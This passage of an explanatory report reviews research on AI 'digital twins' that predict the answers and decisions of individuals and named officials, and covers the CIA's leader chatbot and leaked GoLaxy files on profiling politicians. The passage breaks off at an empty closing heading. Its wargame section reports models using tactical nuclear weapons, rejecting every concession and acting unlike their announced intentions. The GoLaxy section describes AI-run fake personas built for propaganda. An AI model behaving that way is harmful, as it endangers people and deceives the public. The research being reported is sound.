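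The last is hyper-rationality. The twins correctly stated facts that their humans did not know, and avoided mistakes that people commonly make. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, found examples when they ran the original Twin-2K-500 tasks on several other models. One task tests whether seeing an arbitrary number first shifts people's guesses about how many countries Africa has. Twins running on Qwen 2.5 Max gave the correct number, 54, in 99.95 percent of cases. In another task, on the risks of a vaccine, about 45 percent of people typically refuse the vaccine, compared with between 0.2 and 9.4 percent of the twins on the five models for which Zhang and Ma give figures.

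A twin can also show a human bias because its model was trained on text describing that bias. When Peng and colleagues used a classic experiment on default options, the twins strongly favored the default, as published research would predict, but they did not in a newly designed experiment on the same effect. A test that relies on famous experiments may therefore measure recall of published findings rather than the ability to predict behavior.

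Accuracy also depended on the topic. The correlations were lower for political questions and for questions where one answer looks more respectable, since the twins tended to pick the respectable answer. Forecasting an official's choices involves many questions of both kinds.

### How both sets of results can be true

The studies disagree partly because they measure different things. Park and colleagues calculated correlations across questions for each person, whereas Peng and colleagues calculated them across people for each question. Suppose the average answers to three questions are 6, 2 and 4, and a model predicts those answers for everybody. One woman answers 7, 2 and 4, and another answers 5, 1 and 3. The model's predictions correlate almost perfectly with each woman's answers, because both women's answers follow the average pattern. But the predictions are the same for both women, so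 the model can't predict how their answers differ.

Zhang and Ma calculated both kinds of correlation for the same twins. The correlations within people were medium to large, but most of those across people were below 0.30, and on about half the tasks they were no better than chance. Di Cursi and colleagues found a similar problem with personality scores.

Suchecki and Florès (2026) offer an explanation for this pattern in *Answering the persona, not the person*. They gave Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini the background and values of 14,000 European Social Survey respondents, 500 from each of 28 countries, and had the models answer 15 attitude questions as each person. The researchers compared the models' answers with the person's own answers and with a statistical estimate of the typical answer among people with the same profile.

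Gemini's answers correlated at 0.59 with the typical answer and at 0.28 with the real person's. For GPT-5-mini, the correlations were 0.55 and 0.26. The real people's answers correlated with the typical answer at only 0.44, so the twins were more typical of their group than its actual members were. The profile explained 19 percent of the variation in people's answers. On the same scale, it produced variation of 62 percent in Gemini's answers and 47 percent in GPT-5-mini's.

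If a twin's answer reflects only what is typical of the profile, its correlation with the real person's answer should equal the twin's correlation with the typical answer (0.59) times the person's correlation with it (0.44), or 0.26. Gemini's correlation was 0.28, so nearly all its agreement with individuals came from predicting what people with the same profile typically say. A perfect estimate of the typical answer would have reached 0.44, and exceeding that would have required information that was not in the profile. Asking the same model repeatedly didn't supply that information. Its answers varied randomly between runs, by only 12 percent as much as people with the same profile differ from one another.

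This is also why twins can be useful for studying groups. Individual departures from the typical answer tend to cancel out in an average. But twins can predict a group effect well without predicting who shows it. In one of the 12 experimental comparisons that Wang and colleagues drew from Twin-2K-500, people chose differently depending on whether the same options were described as gains or as losses. The effect was fairly close in size, at 0.76 standard deviations among people and 0.94 among the twins. After the researchers removed the average difference between the two descriptions, the correlation between people and their own twins was 0.003. The median correlation across all 12 comparisons was 0.028.

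The familiarity of the questions also matters. Park's interviews covered people's lives and their views on social issues, and the General Social Survey covers many of the same subjects. The survey questions did not appear in the interview script, but someone who has talked about policing for ten minutes has probably revealed how she would answer a question about the police. Peng and colleagues object that outsiders can't check how much the interviews and survey overlap, because the transcripts aren't public. Their own twins had a harder task, because more than half of the 500 questions behind each twin came from personality tests, and it is hard to see how these would show whether someone would share a given news article.

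### Does richer data help?

The strongest case that a detailed personal record improves predictions beyond basic facts comes from Kinzinger and Hartmann, whose German twins ran on three open models, Qwen 3, Gemma 4 and Ministral 3. With no personal data, Qwen 3 scored 65 to 66 percent on 183 held-back questions. In the same setup, 38 basic facts about a person raised this to 70.6 percent, and adding the full record of more than 700 further answers raised it to 76.2 percent. That 5.6-point gain over basic facts compares with 0.2 points in the Funhouse Mirrors study. The best accuracy for any model and method was 78.8 percent, with Gemma 4. The best correlation across people was 0.590, with Qwen 3, which would make the typical error about 19 percent smaller than the error from guessing the average.

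Moving from the basic facts to the full record raised accuracy by 8.6 points on the questions that were hardest for the model without personal data, and by 2.2 points on the easiest. The hard questions were those on which people often depart from the most common answer.

However, the researchers chose the test questions at random from the same year of the same survey that supplied the twins' data. About two-thirds of the questions concerned migration, housing, work or income, and fewer than 4 percent concerned attitudes, values or personality. A model can often infer one circumstance from another. For example, from the fact that a woman owns her home, it can infer that she pays no rent. That inference is correct and specific to her, but it is very different from predicting what she will decide in a new situation.

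*Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* (2026) provides cleaner evidence that a person's record helps predict their behavior. It tested Qwen3-235B on records of what real users had done, using a score where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect prediction. The model scored 0.67 with the user's own history, 0.52 with no history, and 0.49 with another user's history. Since another user's history didn't help, the improvement can't be explained by simply having a long prompt full of human behavior. Even with the user's own history, the score was only about a third of the way from guessing to perfect prediction.

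Other results suggest that more personal data doesn't always improve predictions. Peng and colleagues found that a summary a tenth as long as the full personal data worked about as well. In *Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior*, Na, Zhu and colleagues (2026) simulated three families of economic games and found that a profile with one well-chosen behavioral feature predicted results as well as a profile with every feature they could identify. When they used profiles from one family of games to simulate another, the predictions were sometimes worse than with no profile. Their tests compared groups, so the results don't show whether a fuller profile would help predict one person's behavior. But they cite Binz and colleagues (2026), who found across a broad collection of experiments that adding people's demographic and questionnaire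 data to the prompt barely improved predictions of individual responses.

Much of this disagreement is explained by how relevant the information about a person is to the question being predicted. When Zhang and Ma predicted answers to personality questions, using only the items most closely related to personality worked nearly as well as using everything known about the person, while using only demographic facts did worse. Wang and colleagues tested how American Democrats and Republicans think the other party sees them, a subject on which a person's own party should matter a great deal. GPT-4.1-mini's average correlation on this subject was 0.190, compared with a median of 0.028 in the 12 general comparisons.

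### Do newer models or fine-tuning help?

Switching to a newer model made a smaller difference. In the same test of party perceptions, Wang and colleagues compared older and newer versions from three families:

| Older and newer model | Average error on group differences | Correlation with individuals |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5.4 | 44.8, 23.3 | 0.190, 0.222 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 4 Scout | 80.4, 69.4 | 0.017, 0.111 |
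| Qwen3.5-27B, Qwen3.8-27B | 18.0, 15.8 | 0.195, 0.187 |

All three newer models were better at estimating how far each party misjudged the other. GPT-5.4 almost halved its predecessor's error. Two of the three also predicted individuals better, but GPT-5.4's gain was small and Qwen's correlation fell slightly. Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5, DeepSeek and Gemini 3 Pro, but got their best overall results from the older GPT-4.1 with its randomness turned off, which had an accuracy of 0.752 and a correlation of 0.232.

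There is some evidence that newer models are less hyper-rational. Zhang and Ma looked at 16 effects that appeared in the human data, including well-known biases. DeepSeek V4-Flash reproduced 11 of them, while two older DeepSeek models reproduced seven each. But the older models were slightly more accurate overall, at about 72 percent. Kinzinger and Hartmann found that letting a model reason before answering raised the correlation for two of their three models but barely changed accuracy.

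None of these comparisons includes the strongest models of late 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.2, which could name the writer of an anonymous review from the text alone. A model that can infer that much from one text might also make better use of a person's survey answers. The results so far only weakly support this, since the newer models improved mainly at predicting groups.

Fine-tuning has made models better at predicting people in general, but it did not produce better digital twins in one set of tests. Binz and colleagues trained a version of Llama, called Centaur, on more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 participants in psychology experiments. According to Kinzinger and Hartmann, this training improved its predictions for participants it had never seen, and the improvement carried over to new tasks. But when Peng and colleagues gave Centaur their volunteers' data, it did worse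 than GPT, although they suspect that its older base model or their way of formatting the data may be the reason. They also fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on Twin-2K-500, and it did not beat the standard version overall.

The evidence on models trained on a single person's words is thin. In *Individual Turing Test*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested models built from more than ten years of one volunteer's private messages. The volunteer's acquaintances picked which of several candidate replies was most likely the volunteer's own. Fine-tuning made the model's everyday chat more like the volunteer's, but systems that looked up relevant past messages did better on questions about personal opinions and preferences.

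## How well can AI predict politicians and other officials?

Legislators cast hundreds of public votes a year, so anyone can check an AI model's forecasts against them. Most of those votes follow party lines, so the best evidence of how well a model predicts comes from the times a legislator voted against their party.

### A twin for every member of Congress

Helm, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a digital twin of U.S. Congress*, built digital twins of members of Congress from a database of more than 3 million posts and reposts on X. Every twin used the same small model, a version of Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). The prompt contained the member's name and one of their earlier posts, retrieved because it was close in meaning to the task.

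The researchers first tested imitation. For each of 100 randomly chosen members, the twin was given the opening words of 100 posts from 2023 or later and completed them. It could retrieve only posts from before 2023. The researchers then measured how accurately a simple statistical program could distinguish the completed posts from 100 genuine ones, rescaling the accuracy so that 0 meant no better than guessing and 1 meant always right. The average score was 0.57 when the model received no information about the member, 0.49 when it received the name, and 0.24 (about 62 percent correct) when it received the name and an earlier post.

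Even two sets of genuine posts by the same member differ somewhat, and the program separated them with an average score of 0.10. Helm and colleagues treated this as a practical lower bound, since no twin should resemble a member more closely than the member's own writing does. Sixteen of the 100 twins scored at or below their own member's bound. Sixty-three met the much looser standard of scoring below the highest bound for any of the 100 members. The test is also weak evidence about human readers, because the program compared only numerical summaries of the posts' meaning. The researchers discarded the model's refusals, which made up 95 of the 100 responses for one member, according to the 2025 preprint.

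To predict votes, the researchers had ChatGPT write 20 questions about each bill, such as whether the member supported its COVID-19 relief measures. Each twin answered every question 20 times, each time with an invented post. Another program converted the posts into numbers and placed members whose twins wrote similar things close together on a kind of map. A classifier then predicted each member's vote from the votes of their nearest neighbors on the map. For example, if seven of the nine nearest had voted yes, it predicted yes.

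Median accuracy over 13 House bills was 0.87. When the researchers built the map from the retrieved posts instead of the invented ones, it fell to 0.62, no better than predicting the more popular vote for everyone. The model had evidently added information to posts that contained little about the bill. Some of that information may have been the member's party, because the prompt included the member's name, and a model that recognizes the name can write what a typical Republican or Democrat would say.

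The researchers divided the members into ten groups and predicted each group's votes from how the other nine had voted on the same bill. Nobody has that information before a House vote, so these results were not forecasts made in advance. The researchers also reported results for whichever number of neighbors had worked best on each bill, which makes the results look slightly better than they would in practice.

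The rule "votes with the party" had a median accuracy of 0.88. It has the same advantage, since it uses the votes of party colleagues on the same bill. The twins did worse than this rule on some bills, including the American Rescue Plan of 2021. Helm and colleagues suggest that some Republicans may have voted against their policy preferences on that bill because it was going to pass anyway and opposing it showed loyalty. But the twins did better than the rule on bills where party was a poor guide.

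The study examined whether the twins could help identify senators who might cross party lines. For four bills that went from the House to the Senate, the researchers calculated a "flip score" from the distance between each senator's twin and the nearest House member of the same party who had broken ranks. On the line they fitted to the results, the share of senators who crossed party lines rose from 10 percent at the lowest score to 32 percent at the highest. A lobbyist could use such a score to decide whom to call first, although about two-thirds of the senators at the top of the scale still voted with their party. The House voted between one day and a year before the Senate, so future scores could be ready before the Senate votes. But the researchers calculated these scores after the Senate had voted, and four bills are a very small sample.

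The preprint's abstract claimed that the system "satisfies the definition of a digital twin". The definition comes from the U.S. National Academies, which require a twin to mimic the original, update itself with new data, make predictions and inform decisions. The abstract of the 2026 version says only that the system "moves towards" satisfying it. That version still makes the stronger claim in places, but it also says that speeches, emails to constituents and voting records should be included before anyone claims to have a proper digital twin.

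### How much of the accuracy is party?

Li, Gong and Jiang (2025), in *Political Actor Agent*, predicted House votes without using other members' actual votes on the same bill. They gave GPT-4o-mini profiles of 432 members, each including party, committees, district, sponsored bills and 20 past votes. They had the model assess each bill from three standpoints: the member's own judgment, constituents' wishes and party leaders' position. It first predicted the votes of the leaders and other key members, then used these predictions to help predict everyone else's.

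The system predicted votes correctly about 92 percent of the time. The best older method scored between 86.5 and 91.7 percent, depending on how much voting data it had for training. But Li and colleagues did not compare their system with the party-line rule, and much of its accuracy seems to have come from party cues. Accuracy fell from 91.8 to 80.7 percent without the step in which leaders vote first, and to 82.9 percent without the personal details that include party. Past votes also helped, since removing them reduced accuracy to 83.4 percent. But the model did better with a sample of 20 votes than with a member's entire voting record.

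The European Parliament is a harder test, because members belong to a national party and a Europe-wide political group, and the two can disagree. Kreutner, Lutz and Strohmaier (2025), in *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament*, predicted 27,770 votes that 710 members cast on 47 major proposals in 2024. The prompt described the member and included the speeches that the groups' representatives gave before the vote, with names and parties removed. The model then chose whether to vote for, vote against or abstain.

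About 77 percent of the real votes were in favor, so always predicting "for" would be right 77 percent of the time. The researchers therefore used a measure called the weighted F1 score, which gives less credit to such a rule. For each kind of vote, precision is the share of the model's predictions of that kind that are correct, and recall is the share of the actual votes of that kind that it finds. The two combine into

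F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The best model, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, had a weighted F1 score of 0.793, compared with about 0.67 for a rule that always predicts a vote in favor. The weighted score averages the F1 values for the three kinds of vote in proportion to how common each kind is. The rule has a precision of 0.77 and a recall of 1 on votes in favor, which gives an F1 of 0.87. Its F1 is zero on the other two kinds, so its weighted score is 0.77 × 0.87.

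To find out which facts about a member mattered, Kreutner and colleagues varied the prompt for a smaller Llama model:

| What the prompt contained about the member | Weighted F1 |
|---|---|
| No model, always "for" | 0.666 |
| Name | 0.681 |
| Name and European group | 0.718 |
| Name and national party | 0.722 |
| Name, party, group, country, age, gender and birthplace | 0.728 |

Nearly all of the improvement came from party or group. This fits earlier political research finding that members answer mainly to their national parties. The test doesn't show whether a model can learn what sets one member apart from party colleagues, because the prompts contained none of the member's own votes or statements. "Always for" is also a weaker baseline than predicting that each member votes like the rest of the national party.

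The best model almost never predicted an abstention. Kreutner and colleagues point out that members may abstain when their national party and their European group disagree, and that a language model faces no consequences for choosing either side. If that is why members abstain, the model failed on the votes where the individual's situation mattered most.

### The model's own politics

Without a persona, the best model voted for 43 of the 47 proposals, and its votes most resembled those of the center-left and liberal groups. When it simulated individual members, it was also most accurate for those in center-left and progressive groups and least accurate for those at the edges of the political spectrum.

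The researchers then had a model rewrite the speeches to argue the opposite side, and human reviewers confirmed that 43 of the 47 speeches they sampled did so. If a twin's votes depended only on the member's politics, reversing the arguments should make little difference. The overall score fell only slightly, from 0.772 to 0.753, but the twins of far-left and far-right members voted against proposals much more often, while those of centrists hardly changed. This suggests that a twin is least stable when its subject disagrees with the model's default views, although the rewritten speeches may also have differed from the originals in length and style. An analyst with a twin of a hard-line minister could therefore get a different forecast just by wording the choice differently.

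### Could the models have remembered the votes?

A model that has read news reports of a vote can recall the result without predicting anything. The votes in the European study began in January 2024, after Llama's training data ended, according to its developer. Kreutner and colleagues could not verify that end date, and the data may have included earlier votes on similar proposals. In the Congress study, the model's training data ran to March 2023. Congress voted on almost all of the bills after that, but it voted on the American Rescue Plan earlier.

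Li and colleagues tested for this problem. When they replaced legislators' names and bill numbers with random numbers, accuracy fell by only one point, to 90.8 percent. When they swapped the names of members with differing positions, accuracy was still 90.1 percent. The model was therefore relying mostly on the profiles, not on what it remembered about the people. But it might have recognized a well-known bill from its contents. The profiles also used Wikipedia pages from March 2024, long after many of the votes, so they could have contained information that nobody had at the time.

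The clearest evidence of recall comes from U.S. Supreme Court cases. In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?*, Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave ten models the facts and main legal question of 110 decided cases, without naming any justice. The models' answers matched the Court's decision 91 percent of the time on average, compared with 57 percent for always giving the more common answer.

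### Predicting dissenting judges

Zheng and colleagues designed their main test so that remembering a case's outcome couldn't help the model. Each case had one majority opinion and one dissent, which answered the same question in opposite ways, and the model had to predict how each opinion's author answered. A model with no information about the justices gives the same answer for both and is always right about exactly one, so its accuracy is 50 percent however well it remembers the case.

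The models then received a profile of the justice, without the name. They had built it by reading the justice's earlier opinions and scoring 14 tendencies, such as whether the justice follows a law's text or its purpose, and whether the justice defers to the government. With the profile, average accuracy rose to 61.7 percent, and the best model, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, reached 71.2 percent. The models were from 2026, much newer than those in the studies of legislatures.

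This is some of the best evidence that a profile can help predict when an official will depart from the majority. The models gave the dissenter's answer 9 percent of the time without the profile and 41 percent with it, so they still got most dissenters wrong. The profile also made them worse at predicting judges who wrote majority opinions, lowering accuracy from 91 to 83 percent. Most of the overall gain remained when the researchers removed the tendency closest to political ideology, so the profiles seem to capture more than whether a judge is liberal or conservative. But the other tendencies may partly reflect ideology too, since they are hard to separate from it.

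*DRAssist* (2025) reports that an older statistical method predicted 83 percent of individual justices' votes without using the text of the cases. The method used the other eight justices' votes in the same case, which nobody outside the Court knows before the decision. Its score isn't comparable with Zheng's, because half of Zheng's predictions concerned dissenters.

### Central bankers

The Federal Open Market Committee sets U.S. interest rates at eight scheduled meetings a year, and its members often explain their views in speeches and testimony. Helm and Dassori (2026), in *A Persona-based Rate Action Index*, built twins of 17 named members by giving GPT-4o-mini a short biography of each member and retrieving their past statements. The twins' answers were distinctive enough that a program could match an answer to the right twin 48 percent of the time, compared with 6 percent by chance.

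The researchers then used the twins to rank the members from most inclined to raise rates to most inclined to cut them. The ranking matched the members' reputations in the press for about 82 percent of pairs of members, but a simple average of each member's real statements did just as well.

Helm and Dassori gave the twins the current inflation, unemployment and interest rates and combined their answers into an index. The index predicted whether the committee would raise, hold or cut rates with 69 percent accuracy for 2022 to 2025. Always predicting a hold, the most common outcome, would have been right 47 percent of the time. Predicting that the committee would repeat its last decision would have been right at 25 of the 32 scheduled meetings in those years, or 78 percent, according to the Federal Reserve's published record. But that rule cannot predict a change of direction, and the index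 tended to move about nine months ahead of the interest rate.

Other simulations have scored higher. In *FedSight AI* (Hou, Rao and colleagues, 2025), simulated members read economic reports, debated and voted. The system was right on 15 of the 16 meetings in 2023 and 2024 (93.75 percent), while predicting that each meeting would repeat the last decision would have been right on 12. *FOMC In Silico* (Kazinnik and Sinclair, 2026) correctly classified 91 percent of 218 meetings since 2000. Its accuracy was similar before and after the end of the model's training data, which is good evidence that the model wasn't simply recalling the outcomes.

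In July 2025 Sinclair ran the simulation a few hours before a real meeting, according to George Washington University's *Faux Fed, Real Stakes*. The simulated committee settled on a rate of 4.42 percent, within the range of 4.25 to 4.50 percent that the real committee kept. This was an easy forecast, because the committee had also left rates unchanged at its four previous meetings. In Kazinnik and Sinclair's 2025 version, a conventional statistical voting model that started from the same beliefs about each member gave 4.38 percent, so the simulated discussion had made little difference.

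All of these accuracy figures are for the committee's decision. Members respond to the same economic data, so a system can forecast that decision well even if it captures little about how members differ. Forecasting who will dissent is a separate test. The market is the hardest baseline to beat on the committee's decision, because traders continuously bet on the next interest rate move.

### Chief financial officers

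*CFOs Meet LLMs* (Graham, Harvey and Jha, 2026), the best-controlled study of named executives, used GPT-5.4 to predict their survey answers. In the quarterly survey, chief financial officers (CFOs) rate their optimism about the U.S. economy from 0 to 100. The model played the named CFO of a particular company on the date of the survey, for 6,075 responses between 2002 and 2025. Individual answers are never published, so the model could not have memorized them.

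The researchers measured how much of the variation in the real answers the forecasts explained. They tested several prompts on the same 3,594 responses:

| What the model received | Variation explained | Reduction in typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Company and executive profile, with web search | 10% | 5% |
| The person's own earlier answers | 31% | 17% |
| All of these | 38% | 21% |

The last column compares the forecasts with guessing the average answer for everyone, using the same kind of formula as for personality scores. The CFOs' earlier answers were by far the most useful information, but the model did more than repeat them. Among CFOs who had also answered in the previous quarter, its forecasts helped predict the new answer even after the researchers accounted for the previous one.

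Someone profiling a CFO from public material would not have those earlier answers, so their position matches the first row, where the forecasts were only slightly better than guessing the average. The forecasts for first-time respondents also varied only about a quarter as much as the real answers. The Funhouse Mirrors study found a milder version of this sameness in ordinary people's twins. Even with the full prompt, the forecasts explained only 7 percent of the variation in the company's expected revenue growth, a figure closer to an actual business plan. The study didn't test whether the model could predict what a CFO then decides about hiring or investment.

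### Playing a leader in a crisis

No president or general has faced enough nuclear crises for anyone to test how well an AI model of that person predicts their decisions in one. Researchers instead simulate crises in which a model plays a leader or a government. These studies show how models behave in such roles, but most do not try to predict what a real person would do.

*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with MBA students in four training exercises on subjects such as Taiwan and the Arctic. Each group of students played a country or organization and chose one economic, one security and one political action per round, from menus of three to six options. The models received the same briefings and menus. They chose the same action as the students 25 to 54 percent of the time in the first round and 16 to 33 percent in the second. Choosing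 at random would match the students 17 to 33 percent of the time, so the models did about as well as chance in the second round.

Some of this disagreement is probably unavoidable, because another group of students might also have chosen differently. The study gives no figure for how often two groups agree, which would serve as a benchmark, as people's repeat answers do in the survey research. The students also stood in for governments, so even perfect agreement with them would not show that a model could predict a real government's decisions.

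In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from what it had announced. The options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 percent of its games, Gemini in 79 percent and GPT-5.2 in 64 percent. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing.

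The models' behavior depended heavily on the situation. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. This shift misled opponents that predicted its moves from its record. On the last turn of one game, Gemini predicted a conventional attack, citing GPT-5.2's habit of doing less than it threatened. GPT-5.2 instead chose a large nuclear campaign, which the game's random accident rule turned into all-out war. Payne found that the models often identified the warning signs but still predicted restraint. Dyson and Parent had a similar worry about predicting Putin.

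The studies also found different general tendencies in the models. Solopova's models mostly justified their choices by appealing to stability and cooperation, while Payne's escalated readily. Payne cites a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues in which models playing out a crisis between the United States and China were more aggressive than national security experts and could not model meaningful variation in their opponents' characteristics. That is a serious weakness for simulating a particular leader, because if a model plays a cautious president and a reckless one in much the same way, its choices reflect the model and the scenario more than the person.

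A model's prediction of an invented leader's choice also cannot be checked, because there is no real decision to compare it with. Similarly, a model told to play "the president of the United States" may act like a plausible president, but a plausible president could make several different choices, and an analyst needs to know which one the actual president would make.

### What a convincing test would need

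In a convincing test, researchers would forecast the decisions of named officials and deposit the forecasts with a third party before the decisions were made. This would prevent the system from recalling the outcome or learning from colleagues' votes on the same question. The researchers would also have to choose the decisions in advance, so that they could not leave out failed forecasts. Of the forecasts described here, only the July 2025 interest-rate simulation came before the event, and it concerned a committee.

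Researchers should compare the twin's forecasts with simple rules, such as voting with the party or repeating the last decision. They should also compare them with forecasts from the same model when it is given only the official's name and party, and when it is given another official's profile. If using the official's own profile does not improve the forecasts over using someone else's, the twin has not learned anything useful about the individual.

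Above all, the test needs enough decisions in which officials departed from their party or from precedent. Suppose researchers register forecasts for 1,000 votes, and officials break with their party in 50 of them. A twin flags 100 votes as likely rebellions, and 25 of those are real. It has found half of the rebellions in a tenth of the votes. But if it predicts a rebellion in all 100, it makes 75 false alarms and misses 25 rebellions, so it is right 90 percent of the time, compared with 95 percent for the party-line rule.

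Asking for probabilities solves this problem. The party-line rule becomes a 5 percent chance of rebellion in every vote. The twin could assign 25 percent to the 100 votes it picked out and about 3 percent to the other 900. A common way to score such forecasts is to average the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting a rebellion as 1 and a party-line vote as 0, so lower scores are better. The rule scores 0.0475 and the twin about 0.043, a 9 percent improvement.

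A parliament could supply thousands of suitable votes within a year. For heads of government and military commanders, researchers would have to combine a few decisions from each of many people. A good result would show that the method works on average, but the method could still fail for the one leader an analyst wants to predict.

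## Who is already building AI profiles of officials?

The CIA put AI models of foreign leaders into use without publishing any test of this kind. The other main evidence that organizations are building profiles of officials comes from a Chinese company's leaked documents and from AI developers that caught users researching officials. A file on Anna Keller in an agency's database would prove only that the agency holds a profile of her. Showing an intention to use the file would require a plan or a draft message, and showing that its use changed what Keller or anyone else did would require much more evidence.

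### The CIA's virtual leaders

The CIA developed its chatbot over about two years, and the public learned of it in January 2025. The tool supports teams of analysts who already combine spies' reports with public information into profiles that predict how a leader will behave. It is not publicly known whether the chatbot itself draws on secret reports. William Burns, then the agency's director, said in a New York Times report reprinted by The Star that new AI tools were helping analysts with both public and clandestine material, but he was describing the agency's tools in general.

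Nover notes in *Can the CIA's AI chatbot get inside the minds of world leaders?* that the CIA did not disclose the underlying technology, whether contractors had helped, or how it protects the conversations. The agency also gave no accuracy figures. Its chief technology officer, Nand Mulchandani, praised the chatbot as an example of deploying software in a "cheaper, faster fashion", a comment about deployment rather than about whether the virtual presidents answer as the real ones would. The CIA was trying to attract commercial technology suppliers at the time, which may be why it discussed the tool publicly.

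The agency could test the chatbot's accuracy in private. If the chatbot uses intercepted conversations or reports from people close to a leader, it draws on material that no academic twin has had. It might then be more accurate than the twins of legislators, whose accuracy came largely from information about party affiliation, but no public evidence shows whether it is.

The answers are also hard to trace to their sources. Fortune (2024) quoted Mulchandani on a more general CIA assistant, which writes annotated summaries of public and commercially available data. He said analysts must be able to establish "with absolute certainty where the information comes from". They can do that for a summary with references, but when a virtual president says he would never accept a ceasefire, the answer might be based on a secret report, a ten-year-old speech or general patterns the model has learned about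 how presidents talk. An analyst can safely use such an answer only as a prompt to search the files for evidence.

John Ratcliffe, who was about to replace Burns, spoke well of his predecessor's technology efforts and promised to expand them. He did not publicly commit to the chatbot in particular, and the agency does not appear to have published anything since about how well the chatbot works.

### The GoLaxy documents

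In April 2025 a security researcher sent Brett Goldstein, a former Pentagon official at Vanderbilt University, a link to 399 pages, nearly all in Mandarin. They appeared to be internal documents of GoLaxy, a Beijing company that sells software for monitoring public opinion and was founded by an institute of the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences. According to The Record's *The GoLaxy papers*, Goldstein pasted chunks of the text into a language model to find out what he had. He then brought in Brett Benson, a political scientist who speaks Mandarin and who was at first very skeptical.

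The two published their findings in August 2025 in a New York Times essay, which The Salt Lake Tribune reprinted as *The era of A.I. propaganda has arrived, and America must act* (2025). The university later made the archive public as Goldstein and Benson's *The GoLaxy Documents*. The source appears to have been an employee angry about pay and working conditions, according to The New York Times' *China Turns to A.I. in Information Warfare* (2025). Most of the documents are undated, and most of the dated ones are from 2020, 2022 and 2023, so the archive is a poor guide to what the company can do now.

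The best-known finding is that GoLaxy had profiles of 117 members of Congress, but published accounts disagree about who they were. Goldstein and Benson's essay says "at least 117 members". Defense One's *Documents detail China's AI-powered propaganda push* describes them as sitting lawmakers, and The Record describes them as Republicans. The New York Times, whose reporters reviewed the documents, wrote that the company claimed to have profiles of 117 current and former members. Every member listed in the leaked pages was a Republican, but the newspaper thought GoLaxy had probably collected information on Democrats too. The company also tracked more than 2,000 other American political and public figures and about 4,000 right-wing influencers and supporters of President Trump.

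These numbers are weak evidence of GoLaxy's abilities. Chen and colleagues reported that their profiling agent cost under $3 per person. At that price, profiles of 117 legislators and 2,000 other people would now cost less than $6,400. The documents don't show how detailed the American profiles were or what the company did with them.

Doublethink Lab, a research group in Taipei, examined GoLaxy's files on Taiwan. Taipei Times (2026) reported that the database held 170 detailed files on politicians, including President William Lai and his predecessor, Tsai Ing-wen. The files covered party, past jobs, birthplace, residence, education and religion, and included a short biography. Most of this would fit in an encyclopedia entry, but the database also held about 23 million household registration records from closed sources, roughly one for every person in Taiwan.

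One GoLaxy project came closer to prediction. It was to collect at least 50,000 news articles about Taiwan and sort the people mentioned into hardliners, a friendly faction, a swing group and an objective group, with at least 1,000 key people in each. Putting a legislator in the swing group crudely predicts that their position could change, but doesn't identify what would change it.

The simulations that the documents describe are of audiences. GoLaxy planned to model the preferences, thinking and language of the people it wanted to reach, and created at least 100 virtual characters to talk with them in Mandarin, Taiwanese and English. According to the documents, the company collected the politicians' details to support "narrative wars" in Taiwan. A file would therefore help in choosing what to tell voters about the politician.

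### From holding profiles to changing behavior

GoLaxy denied having built a bot network or psychological profiling tools, and denied any work related to Hong Kong or elections. It said its products rely mainly on open-source data, "without specially collecting data targeting U.S. officials". The word "specially" leaves open the possibility that the company's general data collection includes American politicians. GoLaxy began removing references to its government work from its website after The New York Times contacted it. The deletions make the denial harder to accept, though they don't prove the documents' claims. Former American officials told the newspaper that U.S. spy agencies had information confirming the company's work with Chinese intelligence.

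The strongest evidence that GoLaxy used its data comes from Hong Kong. According to the documents, it searched 180,000 Twitter accounts for participants and opinion leaders in the debate over the 2020 national security law, then used fake profiles to answer claims it considered false. In December 2023, before Taiwan's elections, it recommended messages that would exploit divisions in public opinion. The New York Times could not tell from the documents whether the company's automated system, the Smart Propaganda System or "GoPro", generated or distributed any of these messages. Former officials said the US government had seen no evidence of a GoLaxy influence operation in the United States.

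The evidence that GoLaxy's work had an effect is even weaker. The company wrote that GoPro had "already produced certain political effects", but it was promoting its own system. During the pandemic, GoLaxy used fake Facebook accounts to spread Elon Musk's praise of China's policies and build support for the "Zero Covid" program. Public opposition forced the government to abandon the program anyway. In Taiwan, the Democratic Progressive Party, which GoLaxy wanted to weaken, stayed in power, but in a weaker position. Former officials and experts disagree about whether the campaign contributed, and the election result can't settle the question because too many other things affected it. All of these efforts were aimed at the public, and no published account describes GoLaxy using a profile to change an official's decision.

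Goldstein and Benson made larger claims. They wrote in their essay that GoLaxy adapts content to one person's values, emotional tendencies and vulnerabilities, and that such propaganda was already "operational". Goldstein said of this tailoring, in Vanderbilt University's *AI propaganda has arrived; Vanderbilt experts call for action* (2025), "That hasn't been done before." But they acknowledge in the essay that the documents contain no examples of the tailored conversations, so the company has described this feature but nobody outside it has seen it working.

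Ohlberg (2026), in *Outsourcing Influence*, compared the leaked documents with Chinese company websites and procurement records and came to the more modest conclusion that fully autonomous systems seemed to be mostly in testing. Researchers had found that the fake accounts listed in the files were at an early stage. GoLaxy had trouble creating false personas on Facebook and was short of money. It also had to give each persona a consistent, humanlike pattern of activity to avoid detection, which made it harder to run many personas at once.

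Ohlberg also found that GoLaxy is a typical firm in a large industry. Since 2016 the Chinese government has required its offices at every level to respond quickly to public criticism, and thousands of these offices buy monitoring services from competing firms. A growing number of local authorities want those services to cover Western platforms too. Other firms in the industry already have the data and customers they would need to sell files on foreign officials.

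### What AI developers have caught users doing

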